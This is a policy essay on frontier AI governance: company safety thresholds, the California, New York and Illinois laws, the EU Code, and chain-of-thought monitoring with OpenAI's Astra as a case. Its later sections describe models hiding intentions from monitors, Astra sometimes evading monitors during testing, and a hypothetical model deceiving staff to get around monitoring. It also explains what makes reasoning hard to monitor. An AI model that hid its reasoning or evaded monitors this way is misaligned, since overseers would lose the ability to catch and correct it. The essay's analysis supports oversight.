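Version 3.0 was a clear loss for people who valued the original policy as a way for Anthropic to bind itself. An Anthropic employee, writing online in a personal capacity, argued that the policy had never really bound the company, which could always revise it. Earlier versions had also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair reading of the text but an awkward defense, because it implies that the remaining promises are just as easy to revise. A better argument is that a strict promise is worth less than a modest one if the company would abandon the strict one under pressure but keep the modest one.

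Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. The new version is hard to reconcile with that promise. Anthropic could argue that a threshold may account for the risk that rivals' models already pose. The Seoul text does not rule this out, but the promise would then protect the public much less than it appears to.

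### Thresholds reached in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both reached major thresholds in 2026. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks covers models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also covers models that, given only a broad goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. In August, OpenAI slowed some of its training and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that the model had these capabilities. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold and required stronger safeguards.

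This is about the best example so far of a conditional commitment working. OpenAI wrote the threshold before it had the model, and it acted while the evidence was still uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. But as the headline suggests, OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, so Astra's successors may face different rules.

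Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In the policy's example, developers would normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one:

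9 × 9 = 81.

The threshold in this example is therefore an 81-fold gain in a year. This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the work may not produce twice the progress.

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold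 for a factor of 2. It is hard to believe anyone can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Acting on forecasts is reasonable because by the time test scores show an acceleration, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders cannot check forecasts they have not seen, and according to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on the company's forecasts for future models.

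Under the original policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached a new level without the matching safeguards. Under version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, the main consequences are more safety work and scrutiny. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and external review of its risk reports. It also plans to keep comprehensive records of its AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff or models. It includes the ability to resist even attackers backed by the most powerful states only as a recommendation for the industry.

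Later in November, Anthropic did delay a model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company postponed the public release and limited its employees' use of the model while it improved the safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The 2023 policy might well have required much the same response. But in the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei appeals to the standard that the company believes more capable models require, not to a threshold it had published in advance. Outsiders could hardly have predicted the delay from the policy, and it will give them little basis for judging the decision to end the delay.

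## From company policies to legal duties

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, nearly eight weeks after a California law began requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law didn't prevent this because it lets a company choose most of what it promises in its framework and change the framework later, as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

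New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws. The European Union covers many of the same subjects in the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The law now requires a kind of document that a few companies invented for themselves in 2023.

### Who must comply, and with what

| Text | Who must comply | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
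|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
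| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in New York | As in New York | In force from January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The state laws have two tiers. Every frontier developer has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. The framework requirement and the main penalties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A startup with a very large model and little revenue would have to report a serious accident, but it would not face these fines if it didn't.

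Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies are large enough to be covered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above 10²⁶ operations, all from xAI and OpenAI. But the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic among the companies that the Illinois law covers. Developers rarely disclose how much computation they use, so these estimates probably miss some models.

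All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The EU Code is broader and includes dangers to society such as large-scale manipulation.

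Deadlines for reporting an AI incident differ by state. Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a company discovers that one of its models has been deceiving staff to get around their monitoring. The deception happened in ordinary use, not in a test, and it has made a catastrophe materially more likely, though nobody has been hurt. The company must report it to New York and Illinois by Thursday, March 4, and to California by March 16. If the model had put someone's life in imminent danger, all three states would require a report within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

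The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the harm done. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A deception that harmed nobody might not need a report. Under the state laws, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless it led to injury, death or a catastrophe, even though the same laws make large developers explain how they protect their weights.

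The penalties also differ greatly in size. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $300 million under the AI Act. California's $1 million penalty is 0.01% of that revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up.

### What goes into a framework

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards based on test results, outside assessments, security for model weights, incident response, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

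Most of what California's law requires was already in the leading companies' policies. Legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that some developers reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise says much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do.

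But California's law leaves out the Seoul promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous. None of its ten subjects requires a company to say when it would stop. The closest requirement is a review of risks and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", and the company still makes that decision.

Large developers must also report on particular models in two ways. Before or at release, a developer must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public does not see these summaries, but they add to voluntary practice because officials can learn from them about a model that the company has not released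 and may not have announced.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues listed whistleblower protection as a question for research.

### How Europe wrote its code

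The EU's AI Act gives the developers of the most capable models four extra duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so the EU left that to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and around a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on July 10, 2025.

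The first draft listed six risks that companies would have to assess. The final version lists four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It leaves out large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research, though companies must still look for other systemic risks.

Outside evaluation was more contentious. According to CSIS, industry objected that it went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires companies to use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts.

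Bengio had also co-written the 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks. Markus Anderljung, another co-author, was a vice-chair of the group on internal governance. The Code asks companies to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, as the 2023 paper had recommended. People who had co-written joint papers were therefore directly involved in drafting a text with legal consequences. Their involvement is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between documents, but it doesn't show who wrote which passage, and by 2025 many of the other participants knew the same ideas.

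In the summer of 2025 most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### What California kept from its own report

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise the state on frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders have ways to verify what they disclose. It took no position on any particular bill.

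There is unusually good evidence that the report shaped SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025. In July, weeks after the report came out, he proposed amendments to require more transparency from frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An analysis by the California Legislature states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and the law cites the report in its findings.

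The report calls whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing key instruments for increasing transparency. SB 53's findings also contain almost the same sentence, except that it omits third-party evaluations.

Legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator to California's AI safety bill in July 2025, then removed it before final passage. They also dropped a procedure that would have let the attorney general propose extending the law to smaller developers that posed a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was weaker after the technology industry lobbied. But at least one change went against the industry, because the final text lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 casualties to 50.

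The bill had other possible sources besides the report. At about the same time, Anthropic published a model transparency framework that it recommended to legislators. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to a later California Legislature analysis. The report probably explains why California chose disclosure over the stricter approach of SB 1047, while the companies' policies explain most of what developers must disclose.

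The joint papers could also have influenced the report through its reviewers. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) thanks Anderljung, Bengio and Brundage for reviewing its March draft. The acknowledgment does not list their suggestions or show whether the group accepted them.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026.

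Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That objection only partly explains why legislators removed the ban, since they could have defined the forbidden risks more precisely instead. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, describes pressure from the technology industry conflicting with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

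Much of the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes from California's SB 53. The definitions match almost word for word, as does the finding about voluntary frameworks. SB 53 exempts companies' reports on internal use from public records requests and cites the section that requires those reports. The RAISE Act puts that requirement in a different section, but its exemption still cites the equivalent of California's section, which seems to be a copying mistake.

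Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the remaining differences between the two states' laws minor but meaningful. In California, a company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's law at the companies' expense, and the department can make rules. This rulemaking power may matter more than anything else in the law, because the department could decide how much detail is enough.

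Large developers will also have to file a statement with the office, listing their owners and contacts, before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles the compulsory registration that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023. It is less strict than a license, because a company has to file the statement and pay its share of the costs but doesn't have to show that its model is safe. However, New York dropped the whistleblower protections that were in the first version of its bill.

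### Illinois keeps the audit

New York and California had both considered outside checks and then dropped them. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York legislators quietly removed an audit requirement after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. Illinois kept its requirement despite what the center calls a fierce tech lobby. Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of that lobby, which may be one reason the requirement survived. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026.

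From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework, and on whether senior staff have real authority over safety. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

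This is close to the independent check that Brundage and colleagues wanted in 2020 and the 2023 White House commitments left out. Illinois also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The phrase resembles the "verifiable claims" of the 2020 report, but it is too general to prove a connection.

Developers still choose and pay their auditors, and a developer with a weak framework can pass the audit by following that framework. Nobody yet knows how many auditing firms have the expertise, or how independent they will remain if a few developers are their only clients.

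Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common regulatory model. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* goes further and says they look intentionally coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit requirement. The shared wording shows that the drafters copied, and CSIS reports that state lawmakers coordinated. But the audit requirement failed in two of the three states, which looks more like the result of different bargaining in each state than a planned division of labor.

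CSIS also doubts that the states imported European rules, and points instead to the overlap in people. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then worked on the EU Code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the Code and the California report. This is again the problem of a common source, because a small group of experts and the same few companies advise on several texts at once.

### Three duties compared

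| Text | Publish a policy | Stop when risk is unacceptable | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Full framework to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Yes, by criteria the company sets | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| California | Yes | No | Dropped; companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York | Yes, in detail | Dropped | Dropped; same disclosure as in California |
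| Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | No | Annual audit of compliance, from 2028 |

Publishing a policy is the only duty common to all four texts. It was also the easiest for the industry to accept, because the leading companies were already doing it.

Only the EU Code keeps the duty to stop. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model. This repeats the Seoul promise in a text that a regulator can use. It has the same weakness, because the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can question those criteria, which no government could do under the Seoul commitments.

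The European and Illinois texts call for different kinds of outside check, and neither requires both. An outside evaluator in Europe might find that a model can help with a cyberattack, an ability the company's own tests had missed, while an auditor in Illinois might find that the company never ran a test it had promised.

### A duty to have a policy and a duty to be safe

Suppose two large developers in California have equally capable models. The first writes in its framework that it will not release a model that succeeds in more than 20% of a fixed set of simulated cyberattacks. The second writes that it will weigh all relevant cyber risks before release. Each then tests its model, finds that it succeeds in 30% of those attacks, and releases it.

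The first company has broken the law by failing to comply with its own framework, and could owe up to $1 million. The second has probably complied, although the public faces the same danger from both models. Under a safety standard, the state would set the limit of 20%, or some other measure of acceptable risk, and both companies would have violated it.

A law that requires companies to have a policy can therefore penalize the company that made the clearer promise. A cautious lawyer would advise that company to replace the number in its promise with a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards". Or the company could keep the number in a voluntary policy and give the state a separate, vaguer framework. OpenAI and Anthropic already handle legal requirements in documents separate from their main safety policies. They have ordinary reasons to do so, since each law has its own list of subjects to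 cover, but the promises a state can enforce may then differ from the ones a company advertises.

The duty still has practical effects. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It must publicly explain important changes to the framework, so weakening it at least attracts attention. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework was only breaking a promise. An employee who sees this happen can now report it as a violation of the law.

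California's SB 53 penalizes companies for missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failing to follow their own safety frameworks. It mentions due care in its findings, where legislators observe that safety will partly depend on it. A company that completes all the paperwork honestly but releases a recklessly dangerous model would not obviously violate SB 53, though it might be sued under other laws. Brookings therefore overstates the law when it argues that California has created a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate.

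The EU is closer to a safety standard. The AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. That requirement is vague, and companies that sign the Code can interpret much of it for themselves. But a regulator can still tell a company that its safeguards are inadequate, even if the company has kept all its promises.

### The first year of SB 53

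Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defense of California's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November. They argue that because AI changes so quickly, early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for better rules later. Companies know most about their models, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

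The past year has strengthened the case for some kind of regulation. Singer and colleagues report that once-hypothetical risks have become serious and documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and accessing outside databases without authorization. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. The incidents so far are stronger evidence that a law is needed than that SB 53 works, since some of them happened while it was in force.

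There is little public information to judge that by, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential. On January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is due to begin publishing annual reports on incidents, without naming companies. The attorney general is due to begin annual reports on disclosures by employees the same day. By then, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of who is covered. If the first incident report contains no incidents, it will be difficult to know whether there were none, whether the definition of an incident was too narrow, or whether companies failed to report them.

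Singer and colleagues treat several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to strengthen the field of outside evaluation, get enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These are significant gaps for sympathetic experts to identify. They know the law well but have a stake in its reputation. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the group behind it and contributed to the new one, has since joined Anthropic.

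*Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, describes the three state laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Together with the Carnegie report, it shows that legislators in three states agree on which subjects companies must write about and which events they must report, but have left open how good a framework has to be.

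### Letting companies set the bar

The best argument for the approach is its flexibility. If California had written the quick biology tests of 2024 into law, the tests would have been of little use by 2026, when Anthropic's models passed most of them. A company that has to follow its own framework can replace such a test in weeks. The approach was also politically possible. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. Requiring every large developer to do what the more careful ones already did also reduces the advantage of carelessness.

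Differences between companies' reports weaken the argument from evidence, because officials need to compare the reports to learn from them. The California legislature wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law standardizes only the subjects and lets each company choose its tests, thresholds and units. If one developer measures how much a model helps novices in a laboratory and another counts correct answers to written questions, the state won't be able to tell from their reports which model is more dangerous. New York's power to make rules might solve this, but California's law gives the state no comparable power over the content of frameworks.

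Companies also remain free to set low standards for themselves. CSIS gives the example of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Mythos to the public. The decision was consistent with the company's Seoul promise, but no authority could have forced Anthropic to make it, and a rival might have decided differently. The Commerce Department forced a model off the market that June, but none of the three state laws would let a governor do the same.

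Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on what laws follow. A disclosure law can be a worthwhile first stage even if it prevents little harm by itself, because it builds up the information and expertise that a safety standard would need. If no such standard follows, the most important decision stays with the companies. CSIS suspects that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards the weaker text once California had adopted it. New York fits this pattern well, but Illinois added an audit ten months after California had gone without one, which is evidence that states can still build on the template.

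Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the content of the state laws and override them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A bipartisan draft from the same month, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI development for three years. LawAI, a legal research organization, describes the draft's transparency and incident rules as similar to those of California and New York, with an added system of independent auditors. Such a law would extend the audit to the whole country but stop states from adopting stricter rules while the block lasted.

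The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would have protected developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused those harms intentionally or recklessly. A company that was merely negligent could therefore have avoided paying its victims. The law that Illinois passed in July instead states that its duties do not relieve anyone of obligations under other laws.

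## Monitoring chains of thought

The state laws mostly made existing company practice a legal duty. Korbak and colleagues wanted rival companies to protect a safety technique before commercial pressure led any of them to give it up. Their paper, posted on July 15, 2025, is about monitoring the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. People or another AI system can read this text and sometimes catch the model planning something it shouldn't do.

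More than half of the 41 authors worked at the three leading developers: eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Six more were at UK AISI. The rest came from other companies, nonprofits and universities. Three of the four endorsers also worked in the industry. Samuel Bowman was at Anthropic, while John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever had left OpenAI for newer rivals.

### Why readable reasoning helps

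A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that the company can block an action or have someone review it. Korbak and colleagues cite cases where models wrote "Let's hack" or wrote that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. A check on the actions alone would show the transfer but not the reason for it.

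Models' chains of thought are this revealing partly because of how companies train them. The training mostly rewards correct final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them, so it puts little pressure on models to make their reasoning look good.

Another reason is that nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each fragment of text they write. A model can reason only so far within those layers before it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model can manage ten steps of reasoning before it has to write something. A cyberattack that took 200 steps of reasoning to plan would then have to pass through the text about 20 times, and a monitor might notice it each time. On easier tasks, models don't need to write out their reasoning but often do so anyway, which Korbak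 and colleagues consider useful but less dependable.

They describe four ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Heavier training on final answers could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways. If a company rewards reasoning for being short or inoffensive, the text might reflect less of how the model reaches its decisions. The same pressure can arise by accident, for instance if the people who rate a model's answers also see its reasoning. Finally, new designs might let a model reason at length without writing anything.

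### A request to "consider"

Korbak and colleagues pose six questions for researchers: how to measure monitorability, how much of it is enough to rely on, which kinds of training damage it, whether models can deliberately disguise their reasoning, which designs reduce monitorability, and how to build better monitors. Measurement matters most for policy, because companies can hardly report on monitorability if nobody knows how to measure it.

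"Chain of Thought Monitorability" recommends that developers create effective evaluations of monitorability and agree on standard ones with other researchers. Once credible evaluations exist, developers should run them periodically and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, which describe a model's testing when it is released. They should also consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

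Only the last request could require a company to give up much, and it is worded very mildly. The abstract recommends that developers "consider the impact of development decisions" on monitorability. In the paper's examples, a company with a new design that hides its model's reasoning "might consider whether to proceed", and would explain its decision in the system card if it released the model. If monitorability fell during training, the company "might prefer" to use an earlier version. The Seoul commitments include a point at which a company must stop, but this paper sets no minimum score. A company that measured the loss of monitorability, wrote it down and released the model anyway would have done everything the paper recommends.

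Some of this caution is deliberate. Korbak and colleagues thought that training a model's reasoning directly might make the model much safer, and a firm promise never to do so would rule that out. They also took no position on whether companies should show users the full reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems, but a company might then train the reasoning to look harmless to avoid embarrassment. These are good reasons not to demand an absolute ban, but they don't explain why Korbak and colleagues didn't ask companies, for example, to tell outsiders before adopting a design that hides reasoning.

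### The industry's version

In December 2025, OpenAI responded to the position paper's request for evaluations with a set of tests, described in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association to which the leading Western developers belong, addressed the position paper's other requests in an *Issue Brief* dated January 27, 2026. The brief recommends four norms, which overlap with much of what the position paper proposed.

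| Subject | Korbak and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Develop them and agree on standard ones | Develop and publish them | Adopted |
| Results | Publish regularly, with methods and limitations | Publish "as appropriate" | Weakened |
| Training the reasoning to look good | A risk to study, sometimes worth taking | Prefer not to, "all else equal" | Firmer, with a qualifier |
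| Designs that hide reasoning | Consider whether to proceed | Prefer designs that need written reasoning, "all else equal", until other methods give similar insight | Firmer, with a qualifier |
| Explaining the choice of such a design | In the system card | None | Missing |
| Use of scores | Consider them in training and deployment decisions | Let them guide choices of algorithms, data and design | Adopted |
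| Falling scores during training | Perhaps use an earlier version of the model | None | Missing |
| Showing the reasoning to the public | No recommendation | No recommendation, to avoid pressure to "sanitize" it | Same |

The Forum was bolder than the paper in two places, stating which choice a developer should prefer where Korbak and colleagues had mostly described dangers. But the qualifier "all else equal" weakens this advice considerably, because all else is seldom equal. A company considers a new design because it is cheaper or makes the model more capable. The Forum's example is an easy case, in which a developer turns down a slight gain in capability that would make the reasoning much harder to read. The Forum gives no guidance on a large gain that makes the reasoning somewhat harder to read. It also warns that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

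The paper by Korbak and colleagues was very probably a direct source for the Forum's text, which cites it twice and was published six months later. Both texts call for "standardized evaluations and metrics", and both make an exception for training that improves safety by acting on the reasoning itself. This is better evidence of influence than exists for most of the earlier joint papers.

The Forum also cites a March 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, which warned that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its intentions. Five of those researchers then co-wrote the joint paper, so the norm against making reasoning "look nice" may owe more to OpenAI's own research than to the coalition. The Forum's members also employed many of the joint paper's authors, so some of the apparent influence of one organization on another may be the same people repeating their argument.

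### What the companies report

OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing results. Its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 included a new measure of how often a model can shape its chain of thought on request, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning would struggle to hide anything there. OpenAI later added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the system cards of GPT-5.4 and three earlier models, going back to o3. It also released data and code from the tests so that other developers could report comparable figures.

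Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also disclosed some information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes four indicators for companies to publish. Two concern whether the reasoning reads naturally and whether it is faithful, and the other two concern how well monitoring works. An audit found that none of the three companies publishes all four. The companies have therefore only partly adopted the norm of publishing results, and readers cannot yet compare how easy their models are to monitor.

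Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap because they need the full reasoning to run the tests. When OpenAI compared its own models with others in 2025, it chose three that gave access to their full chains of thought: an older Claude model and two Chinese models. The ICML paper suggests giving third parties access to the reasoning, which would allow independent checks without the public exposure that worries the Forum. Neither the Forum nor Korbak and colleagues asked for third-party access.

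### Astra

The norms had their first serious test on September 1, 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra partly as a "looped transformer". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, explains that such a model runs its work through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. This saves computing power, but nobody can read the steps in between. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

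Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the 41 authors, called the reporting confused. In a statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means roughly how many steps a model can take before it has to write. In the invented example, if the depth doubled from 10 steps to 20, the 200-step plan would pass through the text about 10 times instead of 20. A monitor would have fewer chances to see the plan, but the model would still have to write much of it down.

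According to the online analysis, this was reassuring because a 32-layer model that loops twice should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model. The main concern was later models. Adding layers makes training slower and more expensive, whereas a company might be able to add loops to a finished model with little effort. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another of the 41 authors, compared looping to a "dial" that OpenAI might have set low for now. Several experts told Kahn they were less concerned about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

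Others who had signed the 2025 paper also took sides, and its text could not settle their disagreement. Korbak and his fellow lead author, Mikita Balesni, made statements similar to Pachocki's. Greenblatt had first written that the design might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications".

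OpenAI released Astra two days after the report. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease". Astra can control its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

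OpenAI argued that other improvements made up for this. It judged Astra better aligned than Sol and extended monitoring for misaligned behavior to all outside use in which the model operates tools. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This is weaker evidence of better alignment if the system that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, because a model that reveals less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI's case also rests on other alignment tests.

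OpenAI did fairly well against the requests of 2025. It had built the evaluations, published an unwelcome result on the day of release, and weighed that result against other evidence, as Korbak and colleagues had proposed. It did least well on Astra's design. The system card's safety overview and training section do not mention the loops, and Pachocki promised to give details later. Korbak and colleagues had suggested documenting such a choice in the system card, but their example was a design without monitorable reasoning, which does not describe Astra. The Forum's preference, all else being equal, for designs that need written reasoning is no clearer a test. Astra still needs written reasoning for long tasks, and all else was not equal because its design saves computing power.

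Adler's "redline" is therefore stricter than anything in either text. But the episode does show how little the norms require. A leading developer found that its best model had become substantially harder to monitor, and releasing it was consistent with nearly everything its own staff and industry association had recommended.

A limit on hidden reasoning would be harder to get around, but two more of the 41 authors have proposed very different ways to think about one. Fabien Roger of Anthropic suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without writing. Roger put GPT-3 at about 400 operations for each fragment of text, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and stay within the limit:

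250 × 400 = 100,000.

Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI objected that a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to calculate how much unwritten reasoning a design allows, building on a measure from Google DeepMind researchers. Redwood wants companies to disclose such information. Disclosure seems the right first step, since companies could report the figure before anyone agreed on a limit.

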